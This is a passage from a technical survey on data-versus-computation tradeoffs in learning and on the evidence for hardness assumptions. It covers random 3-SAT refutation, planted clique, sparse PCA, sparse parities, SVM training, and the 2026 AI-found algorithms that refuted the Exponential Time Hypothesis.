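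To refute the formula, the algorithm has to find more contradictory groups than the allowed d√β exceptions can account for. One exceptional clause can account for every group that contains it, so the groups must not all share the same few clauses. Feige and colleagues proved that a random formula has about βd suitable groups, with each clause in at most about g of them. The exceptions can then account for about g·d√β groups, which is fewer than βd if g is smaller than √β. Since g is about d/β², the proof covers only densities β above about d^0.4. The algorithm lists all candidate groups, then uses a linear program to choose among them. The listing takes about (βd)^g steps, so the exponent in the running time is about d/β², up to a logarithmic factor.

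Raghavendra and colleagues extended the curve to all densities between a constant and √d, and to strong refutation. Their algorithm computes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for every combination of about d/β² variables. A vector that represents a real assignment stays the same when the variables in a combination are reordered, but an arbitrary vector may change. The algorithm averages over these reorderings, which reduces the contribution of the noise but keeps that of every real assignment. The table shows the exponents for a million variables, with constants and logarithms dropped.

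| Density β | Clauses | Exponent when fixing variables (d/β) | Exponent on the improved curve (d/β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 |

Trying every assignment corresponds to an exponent of about a million. Using ten times as many clauses divides the exponent by 100. Logarithmic factors matter at this size, because an exponent of exactly 100 would mean about 10⁴³ steps, while one extra factor of log d in the exponent would mean about 10⁶⁰⁰. Feige and Ofek's practical program worked at a density where d/β² is only about 0.17.

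Within the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of algorithms, the curve is close to the best possible. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs, ordered by a number called the degree, and solving the program of degree D takes about d^D steps. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (Chan, d'Orsi and Xu, 2026) generalised earlier results to constraints that need not contain random negations. For 3-SAT, its bounds show that refutation succeeds at a degree of about d log d/β² and fails below about d/(β² log β). *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (Yu, 2026) found a similar tradeoff between running time, the number of constraints and the strength of the certified bound for constraints on the order of a list of items.

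The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 slightly improve the low-density end of the curve. They solve every formula, random or not, in 2^(O(d log log d/√log d)) steps, where the exponent is smaller than linear in d by a slowly growing factor. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, it remains plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(d^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms therefore do not change the shape of the curve at densities that grow like a power of d.

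The refutation curve also has consequences for sparse halfspaces, because the reduction from 3-SAT to learning preserves running times well beyond polynomial. A learner that uses n examples could be used to refute formulas with a constant multiple of n clauses. If refutation takes time exponential in d/β², learning from n examples must take time exponential in d³/n², up to constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of examples would then divide the exponent by four, compared with two in sparse PCA.

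### Faster training of support vector machines

Extra data can also shorten training, though less dramatically, when there is no exponential search to avoid. For example, a linear support vector machine (SVM) learns a halfspace by minimising the hinge loss, which measures how far each example falls short of a clear margin on the correct side, plus a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, and fast algorithms can solve it even for small samples.

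Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, ask whether a learner that reaches a 5% error in an hour with 1,000 examples could do so sooner with 10,000. They divide the error into three parts. The approximation error comes from restricting the learner to halfspaces with small weights, the estimation error from seeing only a sample, and the optimisation error from stopping the computation early. With more examples, the estimation error shrinks, so the learner can stop earlier and still reach the same total error.

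They analyse PEGASOS, a training program that updates the weights in small random steps, each with a cost that does not depend on the size of the training set. Let n₀ be the smallest sample for which their guarantee reaches the target error, and let T₀ be the training time with unlimited data. Apart from logarithms, their bound on the training time with n examples can be written as

T₀ / (1 − √(n₀/n))².

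The bound is about 12 times T₀ with twice the minimum sample n₀, 4 times T₀ with four times the minimum, and 1.2 times T₀ with a hundred times the minimum. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few multiples of n₀. In experiments, the training time of PEGASOS did fall as the training set grew, at least for SVMs that work directly with the features.

Other solvers of the time behaved differently. Extra data let them stop sooner but slowed each step, so their training time was shortest at some finite sample size. With more data than that, it was best to leave the extra examples out.

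The possible saving is also much smaller than in sparse PCA. A standard solver that finds an accurate solution takes about d·n² steps, or d·n₀² with the minimum sample, while T₀ is of order d·n₀. Unlimited data therefore saves at most a factor of about n₀, which is polynomial. T₀ is also roughly the time needed to read the minimum data set once, since that data set has d·n₀ entries. Hazan, Koren and Srebro (2011) gave a training method for linear SVMs that takes less time than this, so it never reads most of the entries.

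### Neural networks that learn sparse parities

Checking small groups of features does not help with sparse parities. If the label is the parity of five hidden bits, any four of those bits give no information about it, however many examples are available. Gaussian elimination avoids this problem by using algebra, but neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average error.

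Even so, extra data can help a network. A neuron computes a nonlinear function of many bits, and this function can have a tiny correlation with the hidden parity. The gradient is then very slightly biased towards the relevant features, and with enough examples this bias exceeds the sampling noise.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied how data, network size, training time and luck can replace one another in this task. Their lower bound covers training in which errors of the size caused by sampling may disturb each gradient in the least helpful way. Suppose that a network has r parameters and trains for T steps on n examples. To learn every possible k-sparse parity with a probability above δ, it needs, apart from logarithms,

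r · T · n > (δ/2) × (the number of ways to choose k positions from d).

For five positions out of 100 and a success rate of one half, the product must exceed about 19 million. The bound would allow half the data if the network were twice as large, trained for twice as long, or succeeded half as often.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that two-layer networks can make this exchange. Each neuron starts with non-zero weights on only s randomly chosen features. If all k relevant features happen to be among them, the neuron sees a stronger signal, because fewer irrelevant features dilute it. Such a lucky start has a probability of about (s/d)^k, so the network needs about (d/s)^k neurons to contain one. The number of examples is of order d²(s/k)^(k−1), for s at least of order k. With d = 100 and k = 5, and constants dropped, this gives:

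| Starting weights per neuron | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.6 billion |
| 20 | 3,125 | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 10,000 |

The wide network searches through random subsets of features, much as Klivans and Servedio's method does, but in parallel instead of one at a time. It is an inefficient way to solve this particular problem, since exhaustive search needs only 36 examples. The result matters because ordinary gradient training shows the same tradeoff between data and computation, even though it isn't programmed to search.

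Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sparse parities, with 50 runs for each of many combinations of training-set size and network width, and recorded the share of runs that succeeded. A wider network could make up for a smaller training set. In some runs, the network fitted its training examples long before its error on new examples fell.

They then tested the same changes on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, where the answer often depends on a few features. Wider networks with sparse starting weights performed better there too, and some of them beat carefully tuned random forests, a standard method for tabular data. In these experiments, extra computation reduced the amount of data needed, which is the opposite of the SVM results.

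Large-scale training often uses extra data to reach a lower error rather than to reach the same error sooner. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) measured the energy used as the training set grew together with the number of processors. The energy per example stayed nearly constant, rising from 0.0221 to 0.0260 watt-hours when each weight update used 256 examples, and from 0.0238 to 0.0260 when it used 8,192. Training on more data to reach higher accuracy therefore used energy roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The comparison does not hold the target error fixed, so it does not show whether training on more data could reach a given accuracy with less energy.

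### From theorems to running times

The theorems about sparse PCA and 3-SAT do not predict how many seconds an extra batch of data will save.

Large constants can cancel an improvement at every practical input size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even after several improvements, one of the October 2026 algorithms becomes faster than older ones on general 3-SAT formulas only at 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also found that no algorithm in a broad class of the same design can give any speedup below about 2^6000 variables. The theorem is correct for large inputs, but no computer could store an input large enough for the speedup to appear.

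"Polynomial time" also covers very different amounts of work. Take the example with a million features and 138,000 data points, where several fast methods have guarantees of the same order:

- Diagonal thresholding squares every measurement once, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or two to three minutes at a billion per second.
- Computing the full sample covariance matrix in the obvious way takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, or about two years.
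- A general SDP solver that takes d⁴ steps would need 10²⁴ steps, or about 30 million years.

Sparse PCA methods that look at pairs of features usually start from the covariance matrix, and computing it can take longer than the search. Iakovidis and Pensia's method for small samples avoids computing the whole matrix. It takes about d^1.72 steps times a factor k^(O(log k)), which is clearly better than d² when k is very small. For k = 50, however, even k^(log k) is about 4 million, while d^0.28, the gain over d² for a million features, is only about 50. The method can also trade accuracy for time, because a less precise certificate reduces the power of k.

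Extra examples also require work that the theorems leave out. Someone has to collect, label and store them, and the program has to read at least those it uses. At four bytes per measurement, the 138,000 examples above take up about 550 gigabytes.

At a fixed problem size, exhaustive search may already be fast enough without extra data. With 10,000 features and a sparse direction that involves only three of them, it has to test 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples, which takes a few minutes at a billion per second. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which require the sparsity to grow with the size of the data.

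## How good is the evidence for the hardness assumptions?

A proof of either hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP, so nobody expects one soon. Instead, the evidence is a set of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, together with the record of attempts to break these and similar assumptions.

### Families of algorithms that fail

A statistical query algorithm asks for averages of functions over the distribution of the examples, without looking at individual examples. Each answer is about as accurate as an average over a sample of a certain size. Diagonal thresholding and gradient descent can both work this way. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues proved a bound for tables like the one that Berthet and Rigollet cut out of a graph. Each column consists of N coin tosses, except that with probability κ/N the κ entries in a fixed set, the clique, are all 1. If κ is at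 most N^(1/2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, and each answer is as accurate as N²/(rκ²) examples would allow, then detecting the clique takes N^(Ω(log r)) queries, where Ω hides a constant that depends on δ.

When κ = N^0.4 and r = N^0.1, each query answer is as accurate as an estimate from N^1.1 examples, more than the N columns a graph can supply. The number of queries needed is still N raised to a multiple of log N, as in exhaustive search.

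The sum-of-squares hierarchy fails to certify that a random graph has no large clique. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the program of degree D cannot rule out a clique of size

N^(1/2 − c√(D/log N))

in a typical random graph, for some constant c. For any fixed degree this is N^(1/2−o(1)), barely below what the largest eigenvalue certifies. But certifying is harder than detecting, so the result supports a weaker claim than the planted clique hypothesis. For 3-SAT, certification is exactly what matters. At constant density the degree must grow in proportion to d, which makes the program exponentially large.

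For low-degree polynomials, a short calculation gives a bound on planted clique. Write each edge as 1 and each missing edge as −1, and multiply the entries over some set of edges that touches v vertices. The product averages 0 in a random graph. In a planted graph where each vertex joins the clique independently with probability κ/N, it averages (κ/N)^v, because it averages 0 unless all v vertices belong to the clique. The square of the best signal-to-noise ratio of a degree-D polynomial is the sum of the squares of these averages over all sets of at most D edges. There are at most N^v choices of v vertices, so the sets touching v vertices contribute at most

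(κ²/N)^v × (the number of edge patterns on v vertices).

With κ = N^(1/2−δ), the first factor is N^(−2δv). The second is at most 2^(v²/2), so their product is below 1 until v is about 4δ log₂ N. For larger v, the product is also small if D is below a small multiple of (log N)²/log log N. This bound on D is nearly tight, because polynomials of degree of order (log N)² can count cliques slightly larger than those that occur by chance.

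Resolution is a proof system for showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. Its rule combines a clause containing x and a clause containing "not x" into a clause made of their other literals, and a refutation is a series of these steps that ends in the empty clause. Many SAT solvers in effect produce a resolution refutation when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas with a large constant ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations.

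*Random 3-CNF formulas are hard for k-DNF resolution up to k = O(√log n)* (Carenini, 2026) extends this to stronger systems, whose lines can combine groups of up to s literals that must all be true. Refutations remain exponentially long for s up to a constant times √log d, at every constant density above the counting bound of about 5.2 clauses per variable. The previous limit on s was of order √(log d/log log d). For any fixed s, refutations are also exponentially long for denser formulas with d^(1+ε) clauses, if ε < 1/(4s² + 2). This allows about d^1.17 clauses for ordinary resolution (s = 1) and d^1.06 for s = 2, while known algorithms need about d^1.5.

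Brennan, Bresler and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, statistical queries and low-degree polynomials have almost the same power. A bound for one therefore usually gives a bound for the other, so these bounds are not independent evidence.

### What the bounds leave out

None of these families contains Gaussian elimination. Elimination quickly finds that a system of random parity equations is inconsistent when each equation has three variables and there are several times as many equations as variables. To show this, resolution needs exponentially long proofs and sum-of-squares needs a degree proportional to d.

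The sum-of-squares lower bound for 3-SAT relies on such equations. An assignment that makes an odd number of literals true in every clause would satisfy the formula, and a low-degree program cannot rule out such an assignment. Gaussian elimination can, but this does not refute the formula, because a satisfying assignment may break the parity rule in a small fraction of the clauses. The hardness of 3-SAT refutation therefore depends on these exceptions, a kind of noise that the lower bound does not use.

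*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) describes the same failure for hidden parities. When there are fewer than about d^(k/2) equations with k variables each, the low-degree method predicts hardness at every noise level, including levels so low that Gaussian elimination succeeds. Adding noise does not make the predictions fully reliable. The note mentions a recent refutation algorithm for noisy parities that beats the known sum-of-squares bounds. It extends the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which takes about 2^(d/log d) steps, fewer than exhaustive search but far more than polynomial.

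Lattice reduction exploits a different kind of exact structure. Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna studied examples that are Gaussian in every direction except one hidden direction u, along which each score is exactly 1 or −1. The variance is 1 in all directions, so PCA sees nothing. Their method needs only d + 1 examples:

1. In d dimensions, d + 1 examples always satisfy some linear relation c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, and linear algebra finds the coefficients.
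2. The scores along u satisfy the same relation, so c₁s₁ + … + c_(d+1)s_(d+1) = 0, where each sᵢ is an unknown sign.
3. No other list of small whole numbers is likely to satisfy this equation to high precision. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, therefore recovers the signs.
4. With the signs known, u is the solution of a system of linear equations.

Sum-of-squares and low-degree bounds apply to this problem and had suggested that fast algorithms need far more examples. The method fails if the scores contain a little noise. It also fails in the spiked covariance model, because the scores along the hidden direction are Gaussian and step 3 has no whole numbers to find.

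To exclude such exceptions, the conjecture that polynomials of degree D match the best algorithms taking N^D steps covers only noisy, symmetric problems. In Hopkins's version, the pure-noise entries are independent, and relabelling the vertices does not change the distribution of the planted structure. Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved this version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They built a distribution on graphs that polynomials of degree N^(1−O(ε)) cannot distinguish from random graphs. An algorithm taking N^(O(log N)) steps can distinguish them, even after random noise has changed a fraction ε of the edges. It uses techniques from error-correcting codes to recover a hidden polynomial from noisy values.

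This conjecture covered planted clique, so the low-degree calculation above cannot settle whether the problem is hard. No one has found comparable algebraic structure in planted clique, where the hidden object is just a random set of vertices.

### One conjecture in eleven forms

Some papers that build on planted clique assume that no fast algorithm can find the clique, others that none can detect it, and they rule out different probabilities of success. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that eleven such assumptions are equivalent. These range from the assumption that no fast algorithm can find cliques with a failure probability as small as exp(−N^γ) to the assumption that none can succeed even once in N^c attempts, for any constant c. A fast algorithm that found planted cliques only rarely would therefore lead to one that almost never fails.

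The equivalence also shows how well a fast test can do on cliques too small to detect reliably. With N = 10,000 and κ = 50, edge counting reports a clique about 7 percentage points more often in planted graphs than in random ones. In general, this advantage is of order κ²/N. If the clique's size varies randomly around κ, the conjecture is true exactly when no fast test can improve on edge counting by a factor of N^γ, for any γ > 0.

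One published conjecture put the largest possible advantage at 1/N, but edge counting exceeds that. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that this error invalidated the paper's results on NP-complete problems, and they show how to repair those results with a weaker assumption.

Another of the eleven forms concerns the worst case, but only among graphs that a computer cannot compress much. Describing an arbitrary graph of 10,000 vertices takes about 50 million bits, one for each pair of vertices. If the graph contains a clique of 50, the description can leave out the 1,225 bits for the pairs inside it but needs about 450 bits to name its members, which saves about 775 bits. The conjecture holds exactly when finding the clique is hard for some graph that can be compressed hardly any further. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, but it allows the hard graphs to have any amount of hidden regularity.

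Berthet and Rigollet assume that fast tests fail at every clique size in a range, which is slightly stronger than the common conjecture. Hirahara and Shimizu leave open whether the common conjecture rules out tests with a moderate advantage at a fixed clique size between N^(1/3) and √N. The sparse PCA theorem does not seem to need the stronger assumption, because a test that detects every signal above some strength would, after the reduction, detect every clique above some size, which the common conjecture already rules out.

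Hirahara and Shimizu prove that several statements about refutation (certifying the absence of a clique) are equivalent to one another, but none of these statements is among the eleven.

Because the forms are equivalent, every failed attack on one counts as evidence for all of them, though the equivalence itself does not make the conjecture more likely to be true. Recent attacks still do not find cliques much smaller than √N. In *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, Guruswami and Wang (2025) let an adversary choose all the edges between vertices outside the clique. Their algorithm finds cliques of √(N log N) vertices, where the previous record was √N(log N)². For N = 10,000, that is about 300 vertices instead of 8,500. The adversary thus raises the required clique size above √N by little more than a logarithmic factor.

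### An assumption that failed in 2015

The 2014 learning results of Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed a general rule about which random constraints are hard to refute. The rule depends on how many variables one must fix to guarantee that a constraint fails. When this number is large, the rule predicts that refutation stays hard even if the number of constraints is a large power of d. There was evidence for this in resolution, a restricted model where refutations do stay exponentially long in the way the rule suggests.

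Allen and colleagues gave a bound that depends on a different number, t. This is the smallest number for which no probability distribution on the settings of a constraint's literals that satisfy it makes every group of t literals look like independent fair coins. When t is at least 2, about d^(t/2) random constraints, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a fast refutation.

An ordinary 3-SAT clause fails only when all three literals are false, so the first number is 3. The second is also 3, because among the settings with an odd number of true literals, each pair of literals looks random but the three together do not. This gives the familiar d^1.5.

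For other constraints the two numbers can be far apart. A majority clause over 101 literals is false only when at least 51 of them are false. Every satisfying setting has more true literals than false ones, so no distribution over satisfying settings makes each literal true with probability one half. Checking that true and false literals balance is therefore enough to refute a random formula. Allen and colleagues found constraints where a similar gap contradicts the 2014 rule.

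The 2013 theorem on sparse halfspaces was unaffected because it assumes only that 3-SAT formulas with fewer than d^1.5 clauses are hard to refute. The later proof for DNF formulas relies on random K-SAT, where the two numbers agree. Vadhan's *On Learning vs. Refutation* notes that even the strongest plausible form of the K-SAT assumption gives at best a quasi-polynomial lower bound for learning DNF formulas, while the best known algorithm takes about exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

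### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cd) steps on some formulas. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it independently. OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in

2^(O(d log log d/√log d))

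steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts assignments, and an internal Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input. Both proofs have machine-checked versions. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports another from November.

Majdoddin explains that Anthropic's algorithm converts the formula into K tables of numbers, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum, over all possible strings, of the product of the matching table entries. Trying all the strings takes 2^S steps if there are S shared bits. The algorithm rewrites the tests for whether two tables agree on their shared string as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which can be evaluated quickly in its own order. It then merges groups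 of tables and repeats the process.

Each further level of this recursion squares the number of tables, K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. After L levels, log K has doubled L times and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(L/2), so the exponent is proportional to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time.

The saving is extremely small. With logarithms to base 2, log log d/√log d is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables, and the hidden constant can cancel gains of this size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the sizes at which the algorithm starts to do anything other than try all assignments. The table gives these sizes and others from Majdoddin.

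| Algorithm | Compared with | No gain below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main version | Exhaustive search | 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, version with the best proven bound | Exhaustive search | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, five clauses per variable | Exhaustive search | 2^275,616 clauses |
| Majdoddin's improvement, counting, one clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | About 2^420 clauses |
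| Majdoddin's improvement, Max-3-SAT, one clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | About 2^1,016 clauses |

For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

### What this means for random formulas

The new algorithms recognise every unsatisfiable formula, so each is a perfect refutation algorithm for ε = 0. This disproves any claim that exact refutation of random formulas takes 2^(cd) steps at constant density.

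The new algorithms are therefore also faster than resolution and sum-of-squares on the problem where those methods provably take exponential time. The restricted-model bounds were correct, but other algorithms can beat them, though only by a slowly growing factor in the exponent.

Feige's hypothesis survives because it rules out only polynomial-time refutation. For d = 1,000,000 variables, d³ steps is about 2^60, an exponent of 60, while the new exponents are still of order d, up to that slowly growing factor. An algorithm would disprove the hypothesis only if its exponent were at most a constant times log d.

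Feige's hypothesis also concerns formulas that are only close to satisfiable, which counting satisfying assignments does not detect. Majdoddin observes that the same recursion can count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, in 2^(O(m/√log m)) steps for m clauses. These counts give the formula's value (the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies), so the method also covers ε-refutation at constant density.

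This bound is useless for denser formulas, because it exceeds 2^d once there are more than about √log d clauses per variable. Anthropic's algorithm handles dense formulas by first breaking them into sparse ones, but that step preserves only the assignments that satisfy every clause. An ε-refutation algorithm can avoid this problem by sampling clauses at random. By a standard inequality, a sample of about 14,000 clauses per variable is enough to estimate, to within 0.5%, the fraction of clauses that each of the 2^d assignments satisfies. Running the recursion on this sample takes 2^(o(d)) steps, so a version of Feige's hypothesis that required 2^(cd) steps would be false at every density.

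For worst-case formulas, Brunner and colleagues recommend the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(d^(1−ε)) steps. This assumption is equivalent to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. If it holds, there is a constant ρ > 0 such that no algorithm taking 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps can tell satisfiable formulas with m clauses from those in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the clauses. This resembles ε-refutation, but the hard formulas may be very unusual. Feige's hypothesis says that typical formulas are hard too, so it does not follow from this assumption.

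Learning theorists may need assumptions between these levels. Brunner and colleagues describe a proposal by Xiaoyu Li that no algorithm solves formulas of total length L in 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The new algorithms disprove this for c below 1/2, but it remains open for larger c.

The margin is smaller for planted clique. Exhaustive search already takes only N^(O(log N)) steps, so an algorithm would break the hypothesis by replacing log N in the exponent with a constant, and log₂ N is only about 20 for a million vertices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis never implied that planted cliques are hard to find, but it did imply that finding a clique of k vertices takes N^(ck) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. In November 2026, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir announced a faster algorithm for finding a clique of k vertices. Judging by the account of Brunner and colleagues, its exponent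 still grows in proportion to k but with a smaller constant, so the algorithm would still take N^(O(log N)) steps to find a planted clique.

The evidence that a worst-case relative of planted clique is hard also became weaker. Manurangsi had shown, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no fast algorithm can approximate the densest set of κ vertices to within a factor of N^(1/(log log N)^c), for some constant c, even when the graph contains a clique of size κ. Under the 1990 hypothesis the factor is only 2^((log N)^(1−ε)), for every fixed ε > 0, though this still grows faster than any power of log N.

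### The other AI proofs of 2026

Three weeks before its 3-SAT result, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received and that none of the results brings a resolution of P versus NP closer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide Claude compiled for Fortnow, lists 103 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. None of the titles concerns planted clique, refuting random 3-SAT or sparse PCA.

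The closest title is about random SAT thresholds, the densities at which random formulas stop being satisfiable. The thresholds determine when a refutation exists but not how hard it is to find. The release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption in many proofs that optimisation problems are hard to approximate. The proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, so it concerns the worst case and has no direct bearing on random inputs. Feige proposed his hypothesis to prove similar hardness of approximation results, and some of those may now follow from P ≠ NP alone.

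The absence of these problems from the guide is weak evidence that they are hard. The model failed on most of the problems it was given, and the guide does not list them. The guide also covers fewer than a third of the problems solved. A fast algorithm for planted clique would at least be easy to verify, because anyone can check that the vertices it returns are all connected to each other.

As of early December 2026, no later result appears to have refuted either hypothesis or substantially reduced the number of examples that fast tests for sparse PCA need.

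## Can the tradeoff be proved from weaker assumptions?

Each of the two 2013 results assumes that a particular random problem is hard. Other researchers have proved tradeoffs from more general assumptions, first from cryptography and in 2025 from NP-hardness, but for learning problems they built for the purpose.

### Hiding the answer behind a one-way function

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. For example, cubing a number and taking the remainder after division by N is easy, but recovering the original number from that remainder seems infeasible if N is the product of two large secret primes.

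Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *Computational Sample Complexity*, used one-way functions to prove the first tradeoff. Each rule in their class has one part that produces random-looking labels from a short seed and another that reveals the seed, but only in rare examples. A learner with unlimited time can work out the seed from the random-looking labels, while an efficient learner has to collect enough of the rare examples. For any polynomial p(d) of at least d, they constructed a class that can be learned from on the order of d/ε examples with unlimited time, but requires on the order of p(d)/ε for an efficient learner.

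*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) gives a later construction that is easier to follow. Let P be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that permutes the ℓ-bit strings. Each input consists of two ℓ-bit strings, r and s. The key for s is the string x with P(x) = s, and the label is the parity of the key's bits at the positions where r has a 1. Suppose s is the same in every example and r is random.

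A learner with unlimited time needs only one example, because s determines the key. It can try all 2^ℓ strings until it finds the one that P maps to s.

With slightly more than ℓ examples, an efficient learner can also find the key. Each label is a linear equation in the key's bits, so the learner can solve for them by Gaussian elimination, as in the parity example. For a 1,000-bit key, this takes about 1,010 examples and a second of computation, instead of a search through 10³⁰¹ strings.

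An efficient learner that needs only m = c log₂ ℓ examples, for any constant c, would break the permutation P. Given a string s with an unknown key, we could pick m random strings r and guess their labels. All the guesses are right with probability 2^(−m) = 1/ℓ^c. When they are, the learner has a correctly labeled training set and returns a predictor for the parities of the key. A theorem of Goldreich and Levin shows how to extract the key from such a predictor, even if it is right only slightly more than half the time. We would then invert P with non-negligible probability, which no efficient algorithm can do if P is one-way.

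The full problem is agnostic. The examples can contain many different strings s, and each rule in the class includes the key for only one of them and predicts at random on the rest. The learner therefore focuses on the most common s in its sample. On the order of 1/ε² examples are enough in principle, and on the order of ℓ/ε² are enough for an efficient learner.

This proof rules out efficient learning only when the learner has about log ℓ examples, which leaves the range between log ℓ and ℓ open. Servedio's *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (1998) had already ruled it out for most of this range when the examples have no noise. The construction splits the key into many short subkeys and encrypts each one separately. Each useful example reveals one bit of an error-corrected copy of one subkey. A learner with too few examples has no such bits for most subkeys,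 so it would have to invert the function to predict the labels that depend on them. On the order of 1/ε examples are enough in principle, but an efficient learner needs nearly d/ε. A second construction raises the efficient learner's requirement to d^k/ε, for any fixed k.

Servedio's rules are decision lists, which run simple tests in order and label an example by the first test that applies. Decision lists are a natural class, but the construction uses only a special subset of them. Daniely and colleagues call the cryptographic classes "of a very synthetic nature", and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe their own problem as synthetic. The criticism is fair because, unlike ordinary data, every useful example in these constructions contains an encrypted copy of the answer.

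### Why P ≠ NP seemed out of reach

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse. NP problems might be hard only on rare inputs. In that case cryptography, the planted clique hypothesis and Feige's hypothesis would all fail, but P ≠ NP would still be true, and a tradeoff based on NP-hardness would still hold.

The weakest assumption that could work is RP ≠ NP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". In 1988, Pitt and Valiant observed that if RP = NP, an efficient learner could search for the best-fitting rule in almost any commonly studied class. A sample size proportional to the VC dimension would then be enough, so there would be no tradeoff.

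The usual NP-hardness reductions turn a formula into labelled examples. As with sparse halfspaces, they show hardness only for proper learners. For instance, finding a halfspace with weights of 0 and 1 that fits a data set is NP-hard, but linear programming can efficiently find one with unrestricted weights.

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), gave evidence that a cleverer reduction of this kind would not help. Suppose a reduction turns each formula into a program that computes inputs and their labels from random bits, and any accurate predictor of those labels reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. If one-way functions do not exist, we can take an input, find random bits that produce it, and compute the label from those bits. This predicts the labels without a learner, at least for typical formulas, so the reduction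 would solve those formulas on its own.

Such a reduction would therefore prove that one-way functions exist whenever some NP problem is hard on average, which would be a breakthrough in cryptography. Applebaum and colleagues show that reductions that use the learner in simpler ways would have an even less plausible consequence, the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that extends beyond NP, and most complexity theorists believe that each level is larger than the one before. The results also cover agnostic learning, but not reductions that query the learner over many rounds and base each query on earlier answers.

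### A tradeoff from NP-hardness

Blanc and colleagues avoided this barrier by ruling out only learners that use few examples. Their class has one rule for each 3-SAT formula. To define the rule for a formula with d variables, they take the formula's first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order and encode it with an error-correcting code, which makes it longer by a constant factor. Each input consists of a formula and a position. If the input contains the rule's own formula, the rule labels it with the bit of the encoded assignment at that position. Otherwise the label is 0.

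The VC dimension is 1 because two inputs with different formulas never both get the label 1, and the labels of two inputs with the same formula are fixed together. On the order of 1/ε examples are enough for a slow learner. If it sees an example with label 1, it reads the formula from that example and finds the assignment by exhaustive search. If it sees none, the label 1 is rare and it can always predict 0. An efficient learner can store the inputs with label 1 in a table and predict 0 for everything else, which takes on the order of d/ε examples.

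Now suppose that an efficient learner needs only m examples. The following procedure uses it to solve 3-SAT:

1. Pair the formula with m random positions.
2. Guess the m labels.
3. Train the learner on these examples.
4. Use its predictor to fill in the whole encoded assignment, then decode the result and check whether it satisfies the formula.
5. Repeat with every other possible guess.

If the formula is satisfiable, one of the guesses is right, so the predictor is nearly correct and decoding removes its remaining errors. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the check always fails. Without the code, a predictor with 1% error could get ten bits of a 1,000-bit assignment wrong, and there would be 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten positions to check.

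The procedure takes about 2^m times as long as the learner. If the learner is efficient and m is of order log d, the procedure runs in polynomial time, so 3-SAT would be in RP. Unless RP = NP, an efficient learner therefore needs more than order log d examples.

The 2012 construction also guesses the labels. Cryptography needs keys that are hard to find on average, but here a single hard formula is enough, because a learner has to succeed for every rule in the class. The barrier does not apply because the guessed labels usually match no rule in the class, so the learner's guarantee applies only when a guess is right. With many examples, there are too many guesses to try and the argument fails. It has to fail in that case, because the class is then easy to learn.

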